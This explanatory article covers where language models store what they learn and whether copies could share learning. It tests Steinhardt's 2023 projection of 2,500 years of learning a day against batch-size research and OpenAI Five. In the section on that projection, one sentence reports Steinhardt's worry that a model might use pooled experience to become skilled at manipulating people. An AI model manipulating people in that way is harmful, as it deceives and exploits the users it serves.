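# Shared learning across copies of an AI model, and the state of continual learning

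## How language models learn, and what stops when they are released

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Such models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. A company that offers a model to the public runs many copies, or instances, of it at once. All copies of a released model start from the same weights, the numbers inside the network that store what it has learned. Together the copies do more work in a day than a person does in a career. Where the learning is stored largely determines whether that experience improves the model and whether what one copy learns reaches the others.

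### From random numbers to a released model

Each weight sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network. A network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through layers of multiplication and addition, then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

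At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training software compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next and computes an error, which researchers call the loss. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The full list of these directions comes from the gradient, and a gradient update moves every weight a small step accordingly. In its simplest form the rule is

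new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and the batch is the set of examples that the software uses for one update. Developers use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same. The averaging matters because any single document is a poor guide: one odd invoice would pull the weights towards the habits of one supplier, and over a large batch such peculiarities mostly cancel. A batch also lets thousands of chips work side by side, each computing the gradient for its own share of the examples, after which all of them continue from the same new weights. DeepSeek's batches held 100.6 million tokens. At that size its training text of 45 trillion tokens comes to about 447,000 updates, and an ordinary document plays a minute part in one of them.

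This first and longest stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning then applies more gradient updates on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the updates make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added a stage in which the model learns from how stronger teacher models would have continued its own text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives much the same outline, from data preparation to evaluation and improvement after release.

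During training, developers save and test checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports results from the final snapshot unless otherwise specified. It gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so later events are missing from the weights and have to reach the model some other way.

After training, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing step is easy to miss. Freezing ensures that testers' findings still describe the model that customers use. It also means that a deployed copy uses its weights without changing them. When a user types a question, the network runs forwards to produce an answer, and no software computes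 a loss or a gradient. Telling the model that it did well doesn't change the weights either, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer. The developer may collect that feedback and use it to train, test and release a new version, but this is a separate project with its own schedule. A few products now complete this cycle within hours.

### Four places to keep what a model learns

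Release therefore ends one kind of learning, in which experience changes the model's weights, but other kinds continue. What a model has learned can be stored in its weights, the context window, memory files or the harness, and these differ in how long they last and who benefits.

| Place | How long it lasts | Which copies get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | As long as the developer runs that version; later versions built from it may keep it | Every copy of the release |
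| Context window | Until the conversation or task ends, or the text drops out to make room | The copy handling that conversation |
| Memory files | Until someone, or the agent itself, deletes or rewrites them | Copies with access to the files, usually those serving the same user, team or firm |
| Harness | Until the developer of the product changes it | Every copy running in that product |

The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's messages, documents, the results of tool calls and the model's own earlier replies. Material in the context can improve performance immediately, without any training, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown three entries in an unfamiliar bookkeeping code will often get the fourth right. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues,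 2026) describes the trade-off between keeping experience in the context and storing it in the weights. An agent can use experience in its context on the very next task, but different experiences must share the limited space, and reading them takes extra computation. Experience in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on another.

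Memory files store text outside the model, so it outlasts the context window, but a stored note has no effect until the software places it in that window. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes this point by writing the probability of a model's output as P(X | θ, C), where X is the output, θ is the weights (or another lasting learned component) and C is the context. Anything that changes an agent's output changes θ or C, and a note changes only C. On this account, an agent that consults its notes is still the same frozen model.

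The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and memory files. Writers define it differently. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, counts memories and skills as part of the harness's state. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, published by the agent-software vendor LangChain, uses the word only for what powers every instance of an agent, and puts memory in a separate layer that may belong to one user, team or organisation. The second definition is more helpful for questions about copies, because a note about one customer normally stays with that customer, whereas a change to the shared instructions reaches everybody.

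Such a change can also be quick. In a system card covering its Claude Mythos 5 model, Anthropic reported some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and left fixing them through training to future releases. Every copy serving that site could follow the new instructions at once, but a copy running in another company's software without those instructions would not have benefited.

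Weights can differ between customers, which the table leaves out for simplicity. Developers can leave the main network unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for a single user or firm. Chase notes that this is possible in theory, but that in practice most model training is done for an agent as a whole.

### Continual, on-the-job and shared learning

Continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without the loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* writes one step of it as

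(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ is the weights after n rounds of learning, sₙ is whatever the system stores outside the weights, eₙ is the new experience, and Uₙ is the procedure that uses all three to update the system. With frozen weights, θ stays the same and only s changes. The formula covers bad updates as well as good ones, but an update counts as continual learning only if the new state improves later work and leaves old abilities intact.

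The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term more narrowly, only for models whose weights change, and explicitly excludes remembering a user's previous chats. Some apparent disagreements about whether current models learn continually come from this difference in definition, since people who say they don't usually have weights in mind, while others may be counting a folder of notes as learning.

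On-the-job learning is narrower in another way: it means continual learning from the work itself, as a new employee learns, without a separate training project. Much research on continual learning did not address this. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the classical work: learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment, its results are stored in the weights, and it works through gradient updates on data supplied from outside. If a developer fine-tunes a model on law and then on medicine, and the model keeps both abilities, that is continual learning in the classical sense, even if no copy has been deployed yet.

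Shared learning is any process that makes what one copy of a model learns available to the other copies. The term describes how learning spreads, not where it comes from, so shared learning can occur without continual learning, and vice versa.

In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents learned on the job but did not share what they learned. Each agent worked through a stream of related tasks, such as fixing software faults in one code repository or faulty queries to one database, and learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. Some agents kept past attempts in context, some updated an adapter, and some did both. The best methods did much better than an agent that started each task afresh, but the gains applied only to that stream of work. This kind of adaptation leaves the base model unchanged for every other deployment, which is part of its appeal, since a firm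 may not want its database conventions turning up elsewhere.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, every copy had the same knowledge up to May 2026. That knowledge came from a training run on web text, other datasets and text that other models had generated, not from serving customers. A common memory file, which one copy writes and another reads the next day, lets a team's copies share some of what they learn on the job.

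### One correction, followed through

Suppose a bookkeeper at a British firm asks a language model to enter supplier invoices. A German supplier has written a total as 1.250, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty, and the model enters it as one and a quarter. The bookkeeper explains that this supplier uses a full stop to separate thousands.

An hour later, in the same conversation, the correction is still in the context window, so the copy will probably read the supplier's other invoices correctly. Its weights have not changed, so if a colleague opens a new conversation, the copy that answers won't have the correction. Even in the original conversation, the harness may shorten or drop old text, including the correction, if the session gets very long.

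The next day, the bookkeeper starts a new conversation with an empty context. If the harness saved a note and retrieves it at the right moment, the model reads the invoice correctly. Otherwise it may repeat the mistake. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories and connected files, but does not retain every detail. If the note is too broad, such as "Full stops separate thousands", the model will read this supplier's invoices correctly but misread those from suppliers who write 12.50 for twelve pounds fifty. If the firm keeps a common memory, the colleague's copy also gets the note, including any error in it.

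The harness changes only if a person or an automated process changes it. The company that sells the invoice product might spot a pattern in several complaints of this sort and add a general instruction to check each total against the sum of its lines. Every copy in the product then follows that instruction, including copies at firms that have never had the problem.

The next release may or may not carry anything over. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. But OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that the company handles data from business and managed workspaces differently from data from personal accounts, so a correction typed at work may never enter the training data. If it does, it will be one remark among an enormous number. Training might plausibly teach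 the model a general habit of checking separators against line totals, if enough examples reward it. The fact about this one supplier is more likely to survive in the firm's own memory file, which is stored outside the weights and can be read by the new model as it was by the old one.

An hour later, a copy serving another firm with the same German supplier has gained nothing from the first firm's correction. The same is true the next day, unless the vendor has already changed the harness. After the next release, the copy may be somewhat better at reading foreign invoices in general, but it will not have the first firm's note. If it misreads the total, somebody at the second firm will have to type the same correction again.

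## The 2023 projection of 2,500 years of learning in a day

The second firm has to repeat the correction because nothing carries it from one copy to the next. In principle, a developer could fix this by turning each exchange into a gradient update, averaging the updates from all copies and applying the result to every copy. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) estimated that by the end of the decade a model could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning this way in a single day.

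### Four premises

GPT2030 is Steinhardt's name for a hypothetical large language model with the abilities, speed and hardware one would expect in 2030. His argument about its learning is only a few paragraphs long and rests on four premises.

1. Copies of a model can share what they learn, because they have identical weights. Each computes an update from its own conversations, and a central server averages these and applies the result to all.
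2. About a million copies will run at once, counted at human working speed.
3. Each copy gathers data about as fast as a person thinks, which Steinhardt puts at 500 tokens a minute.
4. Learning from a million streams side by side is nearly as efficient as learning from the same data one piece after another.

If all four hold, a million copies gain a million days of experience every day. Steinhardt gives this as 2,500 years, though a million days is closer to 2,700. By the same reasoning, the copies gain a million hours of experience, or 114 years, in an hour of use, so a chatbot could observe more of human nature in that hour than a person does in a lifetime. Steinhardt worried that a model might use this practice to become good at manipulating people.

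The figure describes what would be feasible with the hardware and customers of 2030. Steinhardt did not forecast whether a company would choose to run its service this way. In a footnote, he estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could do about 125 years of learning a day, so the projected gain over seven years was twentyfold. He based the fourth premise on ordinary training, in which developers already used batches of millions of tokens with little apparent waste.

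### Hinton's comparison with people

Steinhardt thanks Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the argument about sharing. Hinton had set out its basis in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so many machines can run identical copies of a network on different data and combine the changes they compute. Brains can't do this because the strengths of one person's neural connections suit only that person's neurons, so people pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating. In a BBC interview in May 2023, Hinton compared sharing between machines to ten thousand people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it.

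In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information and that people exchange perhaps ten bits a second. He estimated that copies of a network that share their weights exchange trillions of bits a second.

The first premise is sound as engineering, since the chips in a pretraining run already pool their updates this way. The trillions of bits in the bandwidth comparison measure the size of the message, which is a poor guide to how much was learned. A full gradient for the 552 billion weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 1.1 terabytes. The text that one copy handles in a day at human speed is 720,000 tokens, or roughly three megabytes. Anyone who has the weights and the text can compute the gradient, so the gradient holds no more information about the day's work than the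 text does.

This makes sharing easier than Hinton's figures suggest. A developer can collect the transcripts in one data centre, compute the update there and send out new weights once, instead of sending terabytes back and forth between a million copies. Hinton's main point still holds. Copies can pool the whole record of their experience, and whatever training extracts from it goes directly into the weights they all use. When an experienced bookkeeper trains a junior, by contrast, the junior gets a summary of what the bookkeeper remembers and then has to practise.

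### Two routes to a million copies

Steinhardt estimated the number of copies in two ways, one from the supply of chips and the other from the demand of users.

After training a model, a company can run copies of it on the same chips. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token, so the computation used to train it could have processed about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, day and night, would need 3,400 years to get through that many.

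For 2030 Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. The number of copies grows much more slowly than training compute, because developers use part of the extra compute to train a larger model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training compute between model size and amount of text, the years of work grow with the square root of training compute, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also larger than the rule recommends for its training compute, which raises the total by another factor of four, to 2.5 million years. Steinhardt then lowered this to 1.8 million because good text might run short. (The post's reduced growth factor of 100 gives closer to 1.4 million.) The forecast's 25th to 75th percentile range was 0.4 to 10 million years.

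The last step is to divide the years of work by the length of the training run. Chips that can do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies in parallel. Steinhardt expected a shorter run, which would mean more chips and more copies. Carrying the range for years of work through the calculation gives about 900 to 23,000 years of learning per day.

The assumption of 10²⁸ operations matters less than it appears to. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it once, whatever the size of the model, so the size cancels out:

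years of work = 3 × training tokens ÷ 262.8 million

where 262.8 million is the number of tokens in a year at 500 a minute. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3,400 years again. Steinhardt's 1.8 million years correspond to a training text of about 158 trillion tokens, and this is the quantity to compare with current models.

The same factor of three also lowers the projection, because the 1.5 million figure assumes the copies only run. If the company also trains the model on everything they handle, each token takes roughly four units of computation instead of one, and the same chips support about 375,000 copies, or 1,000 years of learning a day. The company could buy more chips, and Steinhardt thought that one with strong reasons might run ten times as many copies as the estimate allows.

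The second estimate starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Steinhardt guessed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, measured at human thinking speed, and put the total at 50,000 person-days a day, or about five and a half minutes per user. Twenty times as many daily users, or about 250 million, would bring the total to a million person-days. Facebook already had 2 billion daily users, so growth on that scale was plausible.

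Both estimates come to a million, but one is based on chips, while Steinhardt's is based on the text the model generates for users. Chips determine how many copies a company could run, but a copy with no customer and no task learns nothing new about the world. Users do supply something new, mostly in what they write to the model, such as questions, corrections and complaints. In many exchanges that amounts to a line or two, or nothing.

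### What a human-equivalent year measures

The figure of 500 tokens a minute is based on a study of inner speech, which found that people think at about 380 words a minute. OpenAI's rule of thumb that three words make four tokens converts this to about 500 tokens. Reading and listening speeds are similar. But 380 words a minute is the rate for abbreviated thought, in which a word or two stands for a whole sentence. Written out in full, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words a minute. If Steinhardt had used that rate, his estimate would have been under 250 years instead of 2,500. His years also count every hour of the day and night, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to match one of them.

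The larger problem is that the unit measures how much text is processed, not how much the learner gets from it. A million copies at 500 tokens a minute process 720 billion tokens a day. Developers have trained models on far more text than that for years, and the same conversion would also express that training as years of learning.

| Text | Tokens | Years at 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text (2020) | 300 billion | 1,100 |
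| One day of a million copies | 720 billion | 2,700 |
| Pretraining text of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 57,000 |
| Training text of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion | 171,000 |

Llama 3 had 57,000 human-equivalent years of learning before anyone used it. It knew far more facts than any person, but it was a worse bookkeeper than someone with a few years of practice. A human-equivalent year therefore measures exposure, and a model may gain much more or much less skill from it than a person would. The projected day of learning is also small compared with Llama 3's training, since a million copies would need about three weeks to get through as much text as its developers had already used.

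Still, a token from a working day may teach a model more than a token from the web. A transcript in which an agent fails at a task and an expert corrects it contains exactly what the model lacked, whereas the thousandth web page on the same subject may add nothing. The token may also teach the model less, because a million users ask many of the same questions and the model wrote much of the text itself, and Steinhardt's arithmetic does not settle which is true.

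### The inputs in late 2026

Steinhardt's estimate for 2030 needs 250 million users a day, and with just over three years to go, ChatGPT has probably reached that number or is close to it. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Each weekly user comes on at least one day, so the daily average must be at least a seventh of that number, or about 170 million. If the average user comes on one and a half days a week, the daily average passes 250 million. The weekly count is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledges in a study cited by Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

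Figures for text are further ahead of the projection. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. At 500 tokens a minute per copy, that equals 64 million copies, not counting Google's own Gemini app, which a billion people use each month. These copies would handle about 46 trillion tokens in a day, slightly more than DeepSeek's entire training text, or 175,000 years in Steinhardt's unit.

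That number overstates the experience of any single set of weights, because several models of different sizes share the traffic. Such totals also usually include input as well as output, and an agent working through a long task may send the same documents to the model again at every step. But even if only one token in 64 were new, the traffic would still match a million copies at human speed.

Training compute, by contrast, is still far below the projection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of what Steinhardt assumed for 2030. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply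 there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about a seventh of the projected amount.

A training run may never need 10²⁸ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run. He still thinks computing power matters greatly, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

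With 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁸, Steinhardt's square-root rule gives a tenth as many years of work, and so perhaps 200,000 copies. Counting tokens gives a much higher figure: DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens correspond to 514,000 years of work, and if the training run took three months, the chips used for it could run about 2 million copies. The results differ because developers now train on much more text for a given number of operations than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This makes a model cheaper to run for its ability, which saves a lot of money for a company that serves it to millions of people.

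Companies also own or rent far more chips than any one training run needs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Steinhardt's lower bound on the number of copies, which was based on the training hardware, has turned out to be very low.

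The premises about the number of copies and the speed at which they process text look correct, and came true well ahead of schedule. But the projected learning has not happened. The copies that processed Google's 46 trillion tokens a day ran on frozen weights, so they gained no lasting skill from the work. The projection now depends on whether developers can turn such experience into lasting skill, and on how much is lost when they pool it.

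### Later versions of the projection

Similar forecasts since then have put more weight on the kind of learning and less on the number of copies. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that current models can't improve at a job the way an employee does, and that this would hold them back for years. But once a model can learn on the job, Patel expects the effects to be sudden, because such models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". If one copy learned to edit video and another to prepare tax returns, the same model could soon do both, along with every other job its copies were doing. Patel thinks this might amount to superintelligence even without further improvements to the algorithms.

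Steinhardt largely assumed that models could learn from each interaction and calculated how fast they would do so. Patel sees this as the key ability AI still lacks. He gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and predicts that flawed early versions will appear well before then.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a related account on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He questioned the idea of a finished system that already knows how to do every job. A developer might instead release a system like an exceptionally able fifteen-year-old, which knows little about any job but learns one quickly after starting work. He and Patel also discussed what would happen if copies in different jobs could merge what they learned. In this account, deployment is a stage of training, and much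 of what a model can do depends on where its copies have worked.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that updates its model, Agent-2, on a fixed timetable. The company trains the model almost continuously, and every day it replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced. The data comes mostly from tasks the company has set up, such as video games, coding challenges and research problems. This avoids several difficulties with Steinhardt's proposal, because the company chooses the tasks, can often check the results automatically, and doesn't need anyone's permission to use the data. But the model practises what the company thought to include, which may not be what a customer's accounts department needs.

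In a comment under Patel's essay, one of the scenario's co-authors described how developers could move from one arrangement to the other. They would add a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. During 2027, more elegant methods would replace this stopgap. The co-author gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, mainly because they expected AI systems to be speeding up the research by then.

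The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, doubted that the last step would be so abrupt. If learning much from each example takes a lot of computation, copies may pool their lessons without improving very fast. But he also described how sharing could make up for slow learning. A developer can use far more data and computing power to teach a model a skill than any employer would use to train one person, because the training happens only once and every copy gets the skill.

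## Whether a million copies learn a million times as fast

Steinhardt's fourth premise is that a model loses little by learning from a million streams of experience at once instead of one after another. This is roughly half right for varied text, where a million copies working at human speed would learn about half a million times as fast as one. The speedup would be much smaller for a single new skill, and smaller still when the model has to finish a long job before anyone can tell whether it did well.

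### What a larger batch buys

The chips in a training run already pool their gradients, which developers call data-parallel training. They all compute them from the same weights, so the average is exactly what a single chip would have computed from the whole batch, and pooling makes the result no less accurate.

The inefficiency comes from taking one large step instead of many small ones. Suppose a million copies each send in one invoice, all with the same mistake corrected. A model that learned from the invoices in sequence might stop making the mistake after the first few thousand, and could then learn something else from the rest. In a single batch, all million gradients are computed before the model updates, so they all address that one mistake.

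Averaging still helps, because the gradient from any one example is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much it helps. The variance of the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step while noise dominates, but barely changes the average once it is close to the true gradient. The shift happens when the batch size is near the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

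Over a whole training run, the trade-off takes this form:

S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

S is the number of updates the model needs to reach a chosen level of skill, and E is the number of examples. Smin is the fewest updates that would do, given unlimited examples, and Emin is the fewest examples, given unlimited updates. The critical batch size, Bcrit, equals Emin/Smin. For a skill with an Smin of 10,000 updates and a critical batch of 1,000 examples, Emin is 10 million, and the formulas give:

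| Batch size | Updates needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a tenth of critical) | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 (critical) | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 (ten times critical) | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 1,000,000 (a thousand times critical) | 10,010 | 10 billion |

At the critical batch size, the model needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times that size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum number of updates and 11 times the minimum number of examples. For a company with a million copies in use, the extra examples may be tolerable, since customers supply them anyway, though training on them still takes computing power. But no number of copies can reduce the updates needed for this skill below 10,000, because each gradient has to be computed from the weights that the previous update produced.

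### How large the critical batch is

The batch sizes in the millions that Steinhardt cited are measured in tokens. If each copy produces 500 tokens a minute, 2,000 copies produce a million tokens a minute, and a million copies produce 500 million.

The critical batch varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for the computer game Dota 2. For a model trained on records of users' actions, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) gives a critical batch of about 570 examples, or about a third of that when the measure is how well the model ranks its top suggestions. The critical batch also depends on the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and on the quality the developer is aiming for, according to the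 review of earlier work in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the largest batch size at which language models did practically no worse than with smaller batches. They took saved checkpoints of two open models and continued training each at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. This is a stricter standard than McCandlish's, which accepts a doubling of the data. They also found that the gradient noise scale, which Steinhardt had cited, underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. The noise scale was therefore poor evidence for his premise, but its error made the premise look weaker.

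Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used McCandlish's definition and trained about 400 models, most of them small. Their fitted rule is

Bcrit ≈ 0.0471 × D^0.462

where D is the number of training tokens and the answer is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the training text and hardly depends on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that most of the growth comes from the amount of text. For the 45 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rule gives about 200 million tokens, twice the batch that DeepSeek used. That is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek used more than eighty times as much text as Bergsma's largest run.

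Better optimizers can also raise the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the standard optimizer, AdamW, deteriorated as the batch grew beyond 25 million tokens, while two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, held up at sizes of up to 100 million. With Muon, tripling the batch to 75 million tokens changed a 30-billion-weight model's average scores in coding, mathematics and common sense by about a point or less, though its score on one harder test of knowledge fell by 2.6 points.

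### Where the number of updates sets the pace

These figures allow a rough test of the premise. Suppose each update takes twelve seconds, so that DeepSeek's 447,000 updates would take about two months. In twelve seconds, a million copies produce 100 million tokens. If the critical batch is 200 million tokens, the model needs 1.5 times as much text as it would with tiny batches, so a million copies learn about 670,000 times as fast as one. If the critical batch is 100 million, they learn 500,000 times as fast. This reduces the projected 2,500 years of learning a day by a third to a half, which is a small correction compared with the other uncertainties in that figure.

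The projected million copies is close to the point where returns start to fall, so further copies add much less. Pooling all the traffic from Google's outside developers, equivalent to 64 million copies, would give batches of 6.4 billion tokens, far above the critical batch size. The model would then learn only two to three times as fast as with a million copies.

Training on a single new skill reaches that point much sooner. The critical batch is small early in training, and learning a job the model has never done may resemble early training more than late training. If the skill took a billion tokens of relevant experience, Bergsma's rule would give a critical batch of 1.4 million tokens, which 14,000 copies produce in twelve seconds. With those 14,000 copies, the model would need about 1,440 updates, or 4.8 hours. Adding the other 986,000 copies could at best halve the time. The rule comes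 from models trained from scratch, so these figures are only a guess at the scale. If they are roughly right, a company would do better to spread a million copies over seventy different jobs than to put them all on one.

A few hours is still very fast, but that estimate depends on updates taking twelve seconds. In reinforcement learning, the model must finish an attempt and receive a score before it can be updated. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model at Tencent on competition mathematics with different batch sizes. Between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per update, the model needed about 123,000 attempts in total to reach the target score, whatever the batch size, so the number of updates fell from 120 to 15. At 16,384 attempts per update, it needed about 1.6 times as many attempts, and the number of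 updates fell only to 12. (These ratios are approximate because they tested the model at intervals.) The result also depended on retuning the learning rate. When they doubled the batch size without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts.

A round of eight thousand attempts would use only a small fraction of a million copies. If each attempt were a four-hour piece of office work, the model could go through six rounds of attempts and updates a day, so fifteen rounds would take two and a half days. Copies beyond the first eight or ten thousand would hardly shorten that. Faster chips would speed up the model's part of the work, but they wouldn't make a customer reply sooner. If a bookkeeper finds the errors only at the month-end reconciliation, the model gets twelve rounds of feedback a year.

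### Experience that overlaps

The formulas also assume that the examples are independent, and McCandlish and colleagues note that the 1/B rule for noise holds exactly only when they are. Experience from a million users is not independent, because the users have the same accounting software, face the same tax deadline and run into the same broken update on the same morning. The copies also share their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes recur throughout the text that training would use.

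A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If the gradients from any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies reduce noise only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of one in a thousand, a million copies are worth about a thousand. Nobody has published the correlation for a deployed assistant, so the example shows only how sensitive the answer is. Averaging does not remove a peculiarity that all the copies share, so training may treat this week's odd circumstances as general facts. More copies would not correct this, but experience from other weeks would.

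A model also learns almost nothing from the ten-thousandth correction of the same date format if the first thousand were enough. Developers already discard much of their training material for a related reason. Li and colleagues removed the problems that their model always or never solved, because attempts that all earn the same score don't show what to change. This and other filtering reduced a collection of about 17,000 problems to 4,853.

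Pooling is most valuable for rare events. A bookkeeper may never see an invoice error that occurs once in a million, but a million copies that each enter ten invoices a day will see it about ten times a day. In a plain average, those ten cases get a millionth of the weight, so the developer has to find them and weight them more heavily. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate lessons they provide.

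### OpenAI Five

The best-known system to pool experience on this scale played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained the network, OpenAI Five, by having copies play one another. According to OpenAI (2019), it went through about 45,000 years of play in ten months, an average of 250 years for each of the 180 days on which training ran. This was a tenth of the rate Steinhardt later projected for 2030.

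Pooled experience made OpenAI Five better at Dota 2 than the best human players. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that over the following days it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. Those wins include games that the human side abandoned, which made up over two fifths of the total.

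Even here, the speedup was less than proportional. In smaller experiments covering early training, a model trained with batches eight times as large reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues suspected that the gain would be larger later in training, when the problem gets harder. They had not retuned the learning rate for each batch size.

They also found that the data had to be fresh. A game could take up to two hours, and in the first version of the system, copies sent in their experience only when a game ended. By then the central network had changed thousands of times, and the updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, copies sent data after every half-minute or so of play and fetched new weights about once a minute. In tests, learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight versions, or a few minutes, old. Using each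 piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. A company that replaces its model's weights once a day would be using far older data, which would probably slow learning even more unless its method handled old data better.

OpenAI Five had several advantages that an office assistant doesn't have. The game was a simulator, so OpenAI could produce as much experience as it could pay for, and every game had a clear winner. The team also gave the network partial rewards, for instance for collecting resources. A hand-written program handled some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. The network also had only one task, a reduced version of the game with 17 characters, or heroes, instead of the usual 117. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25, the network reached about the 95th percentile of players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match. OpenAI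 acknowledged that the need for so much experience can make the approach impractical outside a game or simulation.

### Copies that have drifted apart

So far every copy has started each round from the same weights. If one copy spends a month learning bookkeeping while another learns to prepare tax returns, their weights diverge, and combining them takes more than averaging gradients.

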